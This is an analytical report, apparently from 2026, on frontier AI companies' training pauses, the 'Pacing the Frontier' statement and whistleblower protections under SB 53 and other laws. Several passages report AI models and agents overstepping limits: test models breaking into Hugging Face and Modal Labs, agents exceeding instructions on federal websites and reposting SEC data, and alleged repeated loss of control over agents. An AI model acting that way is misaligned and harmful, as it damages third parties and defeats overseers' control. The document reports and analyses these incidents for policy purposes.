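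A duty that ends when the company loses its lead probably can't last long. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a two-month lead and needed a year to make a model safe, the duty described in the scenario would end ten months too early.

### The attack on Hugging Face

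In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable research model. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test. According to Axios, the models also hacked Modal Labs.

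OpenAI ran the test on a version of the research model that refused fewer requests than usual, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A model with its normal refusals might have behaved better. But developers have to test models with reduced refusals to learn what they can do, so they can't avoid this danger.

The attack tested OpenAI's promise about "Critical" models. Several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed the "Critical" threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed this when Nolan wrote on July 29. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model, restricted access to it, and never meant to release it.

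Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The pause was roughly what the company's framework would have required at the "Critical" level, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping a promise or acting by choice. If it was only a choice, OpenAI could decide not to pause after the next incident if a competitor is closer.

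### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In its November account of how it manages frontier risk, OpenAI explained that a research model had gained limited internet access.

The public learned of the second pause while it was under way. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, published by the Associated Press on September 26, that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing incidents from the summer. Its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI warned the agencies,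 although the incidents did not appear to have exposed any nonpublic information.

Condon's account of the timing doesn't match OpenAI's start date of September 20. Condon also counted the September halt as OpenAI's second in three months and dated the first to July, so it is unclear whether the August pause was a separate one. To judge whether a company is keeping its word, outsiders need to know what stopped and when. For now they have to piece this together from announcements and interviews.

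Even so, the pauses are good evidence against the simplest reading of the two-company example, that a company always races. OpenAI stopped work on its most valuable models without waiting for its rivals to agree, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged.

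The September pause, though, lasted less than two weeks in a race where the leading companies are a few months apart. It also followed incidents that had already embarrassed OpenAI or soon would. After such an incident, a company has commercial reasons to pause, since another one could drive away customers and lead to stricter laws. Those reasons are much weaker when a researcher asks for a pause with only a worrying test result as evidence.

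### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's November 30 announcement comes closer to that harder case. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

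*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff in recent months. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because they are harder to reverse quickly and take people away from the work that keeps a company ahead of competitors.

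Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This fits Amodei's view that caution can be profitable, but one morning's trading is weak evidence. Investors may have been pleased because they thought six weeks was too short to cost the company much.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, modeled how long this would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the model's median delay was only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland and colleagues think is slightly too low.

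A six-week delay can set Anthropic back by only a few days because it applied only to pretraining. Staff can still run experiments, improve existing models with later stages of training and prepare the next run, so pretraining may go better when it starts than it would have in November. The delay also gives staff more time for security work, which was its main stated purpose, but the estimate doesn't measure that benefit.

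A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and be ready to use its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that using a public pause as cover for racing would be so egregious that someone would blow the whistle. An employee probably would report a flagrant deception, but the argument is weaker for an ambiguous case, because the employee would first have to know the original schedule and then risk her job over a question of interpretation.

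Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Lifland and colleagues expect that if the company did this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. They estimate that a two-week wait for every new model would have considerably more effect than a single six-week delay.

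Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues project that this would delay the same milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. All of these figures have wide margins of error, and the group itself wants AI research paused as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

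Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a law should require a wait four to six times as long. The gap may exist partly because the 14-day wait is an experiment, but it is also a rough measure of how far a company that takes the danger seriously will go alone. Amodei's proposed law would also let the government block commercial releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk.

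Another commenter on the post explained why a worried company might refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think AI has an 80% chance of going well if they build it first and a 60% chance if a rival does. Stopping would then seem worse to them than continuing, even though a 20% chance of disaster is terrible. But every company's leaders can believe that AI is more likely to go well if they build it first. If they all do, they will all continue for what they consider a responsible reason, and a penalty that affects only profits might not change their minds.

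Amodei writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this makes the strategy a bad tradeoff because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, competitors that copy Anthropic's practices will still not be safe enough, and they will also be moving faster.

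### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "the frontier of automated AI development". They meant AI systems that do the research needed to build more capable AI, which could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results.

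The signatories wanted the world to have the option of slowing down later, but did not ask any company to slow down in July. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A workable slowdown would need some way to verify that competitors abroad had also slowed down, and nobody can improvise that in an emergency.

The statement had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,386 by mid-September. A copy of the first day's list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Those first-day signatories included Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later, and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn.

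Of those first signatories, 267, nearly a quarter, withheld their names from a mild statement that their own managers were also signing. This suggests that public dissent on a harder question would feel even riskier, though some may just value their privacy.

The signatories are also a small minority of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that puts them at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior scientists were much better represented, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX's AI business was conspicuously missing.

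The chief executives who signed the statement include Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Altman is not among the leading signatories, but he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies.

The two-company example offers one explanation for why a chief executive would ask for a brake on his own industry. Each company would rather have both be careful than have both race, but neither can bring this about alone. A chief executive can therefore keep racing while sincerely supporting a rule that would stop everyone. Anthropic gave a more specific reason, saying that its own research on AI systems improving their successors had pointed to the need for such tools. Sutskever wrote that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that doing it badly could make things worse.

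A less generous explanation is that signing required nothing of the executives, who could appear responsible, leave the next step to Washington and carry on. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that, judging by his conversations with many signatories, they wanted the option to pause but not an actual pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the wording played down the danger. He said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, someone would close it immediately.

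The signatories also differed in what they wanted. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

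On September 3, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws wrote to the companies, asking them to immediately set up a joint pacing framework, as Schulman had suggested (New York State Assembly, 2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, even though their own laws had just passed. Nine days later, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace, even at a cost, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Agreeing on a schedule is much harder than endorsing a slower pace, and the antitrust suit over their public agreement shows why the companies' lawyers might discourage them from going further without a statute.

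The exempt company in the example would most likely be Chinese. President Trump agreed with President Xi Jinping in September to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China was calling the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic". If each government thinks the other wants a slowdown for its own advantage, they will struggle to agree on one even if both fear the technology.

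China's exemption matters more for a long slowdown than for a short one. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland and colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so would probably need an international agreement.

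## What the law protects, and what it leaves out

An international agreement on pacing AI may take years, if it comes at all, but an employee who sees a danger has to decide now whether to report it. In California, whether her company could lawfully dismiss her for reporting it depends on her job, the kind of danger, whom she tells and, in some cases, how many people might die.

### Who can report what under SB 53

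The transparency part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets out what AI companies must publish and report to the state, and the Labor Code part protects their staff. These staff protections apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. In January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information. Others have probably passed the computing threshold since then, but companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, so some employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

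Covered employees get the strongest protection. The law defines them by their responsibilities rather than by job title. LawAI thinks the definition could cover most people whose work relates to AI safety, or only the few who deal with catastrophic risk, and that a court may have to decide. An engineer who helps keep model weights secure has a decent case for qualifying, because the Labor Code part of the law treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident if it causes loss of property. The transparency part, which determines what the company must report, treats such a theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

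A covered employee can report a breach of the transparency part. She can also report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The risk must involve a model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
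- evading the control of its developer or user

A whistleblower needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals a danger or a breach, so the law protects her even if she makes an honest and reasonable mistake.

This list omits some large dangers. LawAI notes that the harm must come from a single incident, so a model that threatened hundreds of people at different times and in different ways might not qualify. It also reads the law as excluding any cyberattack that a person told the model to carry out, however large. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can kill people too, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. The law would probably not protect an employee worried about a lawful military use of her company's model.

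A covered employee can take her report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company cannot use a contract or a policy to stop her. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States', but this hardly matters, since the US Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. Neither Luskin nor LawAI can tell whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, which matters more. An outside evaluator such as METR is not on the list.

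Only large frontier developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. A covered employee can use it if she believes in good faith that there is a danger or a breach, but LawAI points out that protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which is a higher standard. Suppose the researcher with the twelve missing test runs had only overheard colleagues discussing them at lunch. She could report this in good faith, but if the company identified and demoted her, she might have no claim under SB 53, because a rumour may not amount to reasonable cause. LawAI adds that the law does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify an anonymous reporter.

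The law also sets few requirements for how the channel should work, beyond the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to officers and directors. The channel must be "reasonable", and LawAI worries that a company could let its own lawyers run it, or an executive who might be accused in a report. Companies must, however, tell covered employees about their rights, through either a workplace notice or a written notice each year.

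### How SB 53 joins the older Labor Code

California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It forbids retaliation against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, whether to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate. According to LawAI's account, the law has two gaps that matter for AI: it does not cover contractors, and it does not protect reports of something dangerous but legal.

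SB 53 protects employees who report dangers that break no law, but only covered employees and only for dangers above the catastrophic threshold. It also makes some conduct by large frontier developers illegal, which any of their employees, covered or not, can then report under section 1102.5. A large frontier developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own safety framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, fails to publish a required report on a new model, or does not tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The deadline is 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

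SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover reports to different recipients. Companies report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which is also a sensible place for an employee to report a dangerous model. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells that office about a breach of the law, because it covers reports to any government agency. But SB 53 does not list the office as a recipient for warnings about dangers that are still legal, so the employee would have to take such a warning to the Attorney General.

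Vague wording in a company's framework limits what staff can safely disclose as well as what the state can enforce. An engineer can report a breach if the framework promises three weeks of outside testing and the company allows only one week, but she has nothing definite to report if it promises testing "as appropriate".

### What retaliation could cost a company

California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, and SB 53 did not raise that amount. A large frontier developer has yearly revenue above $500 million, so each fine is less than 0.002% of its yearly revenue. LawAI argues that a $10,000 fine would not deter a company of this size. The maximum penalty for breaking the transparency rules is $1 million, though only the Attorney General can sue for it.

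A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company much more than the fine. Suppose a researcher earns $400,000 a year and loses shares worth $1.6 million when the company dismisses her. If a court awarded her a year's pay and the value of the shares, the company would owe $2 million, or 200 times the fine, and might also have to pay her legal fees.

It is uncertain whether a court would award damages. LawAI expects successful whistleblowers to get them. Luskin objects that SB 53 does not spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages, as whistleblower laws normally do. Both have a point, because the section provides for court orders and lawyers' fees and leaves the employee to find other remedies elsewhere in California law. Damages may well be available there, but the company's lawyers can make her argue for them first. Luskin adds that SB 53 lets companies send such disputes to private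 arbitration, where other staff might never learn the result.

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee must show that her report was probably one of the reasons she was dismissed. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If it says it fired her for sharing a document, it will need strong evidence that it would have fired someone who shared the same document but never raised a concern. This rule would help in cases like the one Sayidali and colleagues describe, in which almost nobody could prove a motive. It helps an anonymous reporter less, because she must first show that the company knew or suspected who she was.

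A judge can also order temporary relief before the trial with reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether other employees would be afraid to speak up, and the company cannot suspend the order by appealing. An early order may be worth more than a larger award three years later to an employee who has to pay rent or keep a visa.

### How the bill shrank in September 2025

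In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that SB 53 would require transparency from the largest AI companies, following the model Newsom's experts had recommended. Early drafts protected employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. The San Francisco Public Press found that between September 2 and 5, legislators replaced dozens of lines and restricted the new protection to covered employees. The California Legislature's analysis dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5. Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

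The signed version weakened other provisions too. It cut the maximum fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, dropped the requirement for outside audits, and let companies remove trade secrets from the reports they publish. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law had been weakened after lobbying by the technology industry.

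The public still does not know who asked for which change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and a spokesperson said his office could not name the people involved. The newspaper requested legislative records and received letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. It found that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the bill. Gandhi of Encode said companies had raised concerns about insiders revealing proprietary information. This is good evidence that companies wanted a narrower law, but it does not show that any of them wrote the definition of a covered employee.

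SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators, who lost their coverage at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, a non-disclosure agreement can stop the evaluator from taking it to the board or a regulator. This omission may matter more since September 2026, when Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, the two bills on independent testing that OpenAI had supported. The bills made California the third state, after Connecticut and Virginia, with an official framework for AI audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If more outsiders examine models, more of the people who discover dangers will lack SB 53's protection.

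### Does the law protect a warning before anyone gets hurt?

Critics say SB 53 mostly does not protect warnings made before harm occurs. The San Francisco Public Press listed such warnings as "not protected" in a table comparing whistleblower laws, although its article made an exception for someone who predicts a catastrophe. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. LawAI reads the law as protecting reports of catastrophic risks before any harm occurs. When the newspaper asked Wiener, he said, "I think it would be before or after."

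The text supports Wiener and LawAI on catastrophic risks. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities "will" contribute to mass casualties or enormous damage, so an employee can report one before anyone is hurt. She needs only reasonable cause to believe her prediction, not proof. She can also report a breach of the transparency rules, such as a skipped test, even if it has harmed nobody.

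The law lists four critical safety incidents. The Labor Code part uses this list only to define who is a covered employee, and the transparency part uses it to define what a company must report to the state. The list seems to have misled the critics. The newspaper treated it as a list of what staff may report, and Luskin, who objects to it on similar grounds, mentions only the three incidents in which harm has already happened. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

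The critics are right about smaller dangers. Suppose a covered employee fears that her company will lose control of a model and that three people will be injured. If the company has broken no law, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her warning. Once the three people are injured, the company must report the incident, and if it doesn't, the law protects any employee who tells the authorities. So when a danger threatens between one and 50 people and less than $1 billion of property, protection will often begin only after the accident.

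The companies' own duty to report also begins late. Ganz and Koch note that a developer does not have to tell the state about a specific danger from a released model until harm has occurred. Before then, an employee may be the only person willing to report it. The developer must report a deceptive model before it causes harm, and must give the state confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but the developer writes those summaries itself.

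No court appears to have interpreted these provisions yet. A judge could read "specific and substantial danger" strictly and require more than a worrying test result. Partly for that reason, a cautious lawyer might still advise an employee to look for a breach of the law as well.

### Three people who see the same danger

Suppose a large frontier developer has a model that could break into hospital networks without human help and switch off life-support equipment, and tests suggest that one such attack would kill 60 people. If the developer has followed its safety framework and published nothing misleading, it has not broken the law.

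Three people in California see the test logs: a safety researcher on the company's staff, a red-teamer on a six-week contract, and an engineer who keeps the company's data centre running. The table shows what protection each has against retaliation under SB 53 and section 1102.5, depending on whom they tell about the danger.

| Who reports | To a manager | To the Attorney General | To an outside safety group | To a journalist |
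|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Contracted red-teamer | No | No | No | No |
| Data-centre engineer | Probably not | Probably not | No | No |

The researcher is a covered employee, and the danger is above the threshold. The red-teamer has the same evidence, and perhaps found the problem, but is not an employee. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company for a long period could argue in court that she is an employee, but that would be hard to argue after six weeks.

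The engineer is an employee, but SB 53 probably doesn't cover her unless her job includes protecting model weights or something similar. Luskin suggests that staff the law leaves out might instead sue under a general California rule against firing people for reasons that offend public policy. The engineer could try that, but her claim would depend on a judge's view of public policy rather than on a statute that describes her situation.

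Now suppose that the attack would kill 40 people instead of 60, seriously injure nobody else and cause less than $1 billion in damage. The researcher loses her protection too, and every entry in the table becomes "No". If the company had also skipped a test that its framework requires, the result would change again:

| Who reports to a manager or the Attorney General | 60 deaths, no law broken | 40 deaths, no law broken | 40 deaths, required test skipped |
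|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | Yes | No | Yes |
| Contracted red-teamer | No | No | No |
| Data-centre engineer | Probably not | No | Yes |

In the last column, the researcher and the engineer are protected if they report the skipped test, regardless of the number of deaths. This gives them a reason to put the test at the top of their report and the 40 patients below it, a strange incentive for a safety law to create.

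These numbers describe how many people one attack would kill, and an average can be misleading here. A one-in-ten chance of an attack that kills 400 people also averages 40 deaths, but it could qualify because the attack would kill more than 50 people. Serious injuries count too, so an attack that caused 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would pass the threshold.

Nobody could predict whether an event would kill 40 people or 60. An honest estimate might range from 5 to 500, and the researcher could reasonably argue that this gave her reason to believe the threshold was met. But she would be arguing this after losing her job. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will discourage people from reporting, and it seems more likely to silence them than the threshold itself.

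### New York, the European Union and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it makes large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported that Hochul at one point proposed replacing the whole bill with text almost identical to SB 53, but the bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions on accountability. New York relies on its existing labour law to protect staff.

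That older law, Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, is broader than SB 53 in the ways that matter most here. It protects a worker who reasonably believes that an employer's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. It sets no minimum number of deaths, and LawAI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. It also covers individual contractors. The law would probably protect all three people in the example if they worked in New York and told a manager, then a public body, about the 40 deaths. They would normally have to try to alert the employer before going to the public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. New York's civil penalty is also capped at $10,000, but the statute lists reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious retaliation, punitive damages.

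The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, and relatives who could suffer retaliation through their work. LawAI considers this last group important in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. The directive covers breaches that have already happened and those that are very likely to happen.

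Of these laws, only the directive protects employees who go public, and only in limited circumstances. An employee is usually protected if she has already made a report and it has brought no appropriate action within three months, but she need not wait if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Her protection would be uncertain if she privately told an outside safety group, because that is not clearly an official report or a public disclosure.

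Unlike New York's law, the directive covers only reports of breaches of EU law. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignored the danger to the hospitals would probably be in breach, whether the likely toll was 40 or 60. It is less clear whether the directive could help someone employed in San Francisco. The EU's AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, and Ganz and Koch think American insiders might use it if they cannot find an expert official at home. But a European official who reads the report has no obvious way to stop a Californian employer from firing the person who sent it.

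The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, would be the most useful of these laws for American staff. Senator Charles Grassley proposed it in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Luskin, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors without requiring a minimum level of deaths or damage, or proof that anyone broke the law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration. Federal protection was still only a proposal when Sayidali and colleagues discussed it in August 2026. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

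| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Covers contractors? | Covers legal dangers? | Covers going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | No | Only catastrophic risks, and only for covered employees | No |
| California, section 1102.5 | In force | No | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU directive, for the AI Act | In force | Yes | No | In some cases |
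| S. 1792 | Proposed | Yes | Yes | No |

Some laws in the table cover dangers that break no law. California's rule on these dangers is the narrowest, and a large share of the people who build frontier models work there. The gap between California and New York is hard to justify on technical grounds, because a contractor's knowledge of a dangerous model is just as useful to the public whether she discovered it in San Francisco or Manhattan.

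### Could Washington override the state laws?

President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directs the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. It also threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that keep them. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the order depends on courts overturning the laws or states abandoning them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) reports that SB 53 was still in force a year later and had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

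Congress could do more by passing a law such as the Great American AI Act, which would override state laws for three years. In June, a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). No such override had become law by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so Congress would not need to repeal it.

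A federal override of SB 53 could remove protection from staff even if it never mentioned whistleblowers. Most employees are protected when they report an AI company's broken safety promises only because SB 53 made those promises legal duties. If Congress set the duties aside and left the Labor Code alone, section 1102.5 would still protect reports of lawbreaking, but far fewer broken promises would count as lawbreaking. Covered employees might keep the right to report a catastrophic risk, since that right does not depend on a breach. The data-centre engineer who knew about the skipped test would again have no protection.

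A federal law could avoid this by including its own whistleblower section, and S. 1792 would be a good source for it. If Congress overrode state laws first and left whistleblower protections for later, the largest group of AI workers in the country could have fewer rights in the meantime than they have now.

### Enforcement so far

California does not yet appear to have fined anyone under SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

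*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the attack on Hugging Face met SB 53's reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and according to Constantin these did not trigger the law either. The changes OpenAI requested in August would extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would improve companies' reporting to the state, but they would help staff only if the Legislature also changed the Labor Code's list of incidents, which determines who is a covered employee.

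The state has pursued OpenAI under older laws. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena, served on September 29, and said the office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The title page of the November complaint against OpenAI cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute.

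The complaint illustrates why the state needs insiders. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, according to the complaint. CyberScoop had asked OpenAI for comment but had not received a reply when it published *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). If the allegations are true, an employee who knows about the other incidents could give the state the details that OpenAI withheld.

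The law would probably protect an OpenAI employee who reported watching the agents escape. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it kept its experimental tests under strict control. If she reasonably believed that this assurance was misleading about catastrophic risk, she could report a breach of SB 53 even if she were not a covered employee. Section 1102.5 also protects employees who give evidence of lawbreaking to a public body that is investigating. A contracted tester who had watched the same escape would have neither protection.

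An employee also needs to believe that someone in government will understand her concerns. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of staff at frontier developers in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They do not give the number of respondents, so the result may rest on a handful of people. California has begun to hire people who might understand such concerns. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office was looking for an AI expert, and one of the researchers who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since joined the Office of Emergency Services.

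From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly report with anonymised totals on the warnings covered employees have sent to the office. These will be among the first official figures on whistleblowing at frontier developers. They will not include warnings that stayed inside a company. A low number could mean that staff saw little to report, that companies dealt with the problems themselves, or that staff did not think the law would protect them.

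## What other industries show about hotlines and legal protection

California will soon count the warnings it receives from AI company employees, but other industries have collected such reports for decades. Researchers have used those reports mostly to study fraud and workplace misconduct. Aviation and nuclear power are closer to AI in the harm a missed warning can do.

### Companies that hear more complaints

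Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits, even though more reports could mean more wrongdoing.

In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the two researchers reported the size of the effect from an earlier draft of their paper. They compared companies whose use of the reporting system differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average company and one that used it more than five in six companies did. The company with higher use had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the following year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to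 6.9% and 20.4%.

This is a correlation, and good management could explain both the heavier hotline use and the fewer lawsuits. Companies with weaker governance used their systems less, as did those with more signs of earnings management in their accounts. But if trouble at a company caused both complaints and lawsuits, the companies with the busiest hotlines would have the most lawsuits. They had fewer, which makes the result more persuasive than most correlations.

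The study gives AI companies good reason not to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because lawsuits and fines follow harms that the law already recognises, and many of the reports concerned matters such as harassment, theft and workplace safety. An AI company could handle those reports well, face fewer lawsuits as a result, and still ignore a report about a dangerous model.

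### Testing the hotlines

In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School tested hotlines by sending four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. At a fifth of them, he met an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong website. About 10% did not respond promptly.

*The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier draft, describes the inquiries, which concerned financial manipulation, bribery, harassment and discrimination. Soltes used each one to ask the company what to do, and allowed two weeks for a reply. He also found that 13% of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, and that companies with recent violations or predicted weaknesses in their internal controls were more likely to do so.

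These were large companies, and US law had effectively required listed companies to have an anonymous channel for accounting complaints since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. But the auditors' usual job did not include checking that the hotline worked, and regulators had not historically checked either. SB 53 has created a similar duty for large AI developers, and California could copy Soltes's test at very little cost.

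Most companies answered Soltes, which counts against the view that hotlines are only for show. But a company can answer a report without investigating it. Soltes quotes an audit manager at the security company ADT, where more than seven hotline calls over two years pointed to the same theft before anyone investigated properly. The scheme cost the company over $100,000, and the manager thought acting on the first call might have kept the loss to $7,000.

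At an AI company, the investigator would also have to understand the experiment. A company would pass Soltes's test by sending a polite reply within two days, even if it never found an error in the experiment's summary. A harder version would suit AI companies better. With the board's consent, an outsider could submit a concern about a summary that contains a deliberate error and see whether anyone checks the summary against the logs.

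People may also stop using a reporting channel if their reports have little effect. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Participants made almost no reports, and misconduct rose. A laboratory cannot reproduce a career or a friendship with the accused, so the size of the effect is probably different in AI companies. But employees there may well stay silent for the same reason, since a researcher who sees a colleague's warning ignored can expect the same response to her own.

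### Who exposes fraud

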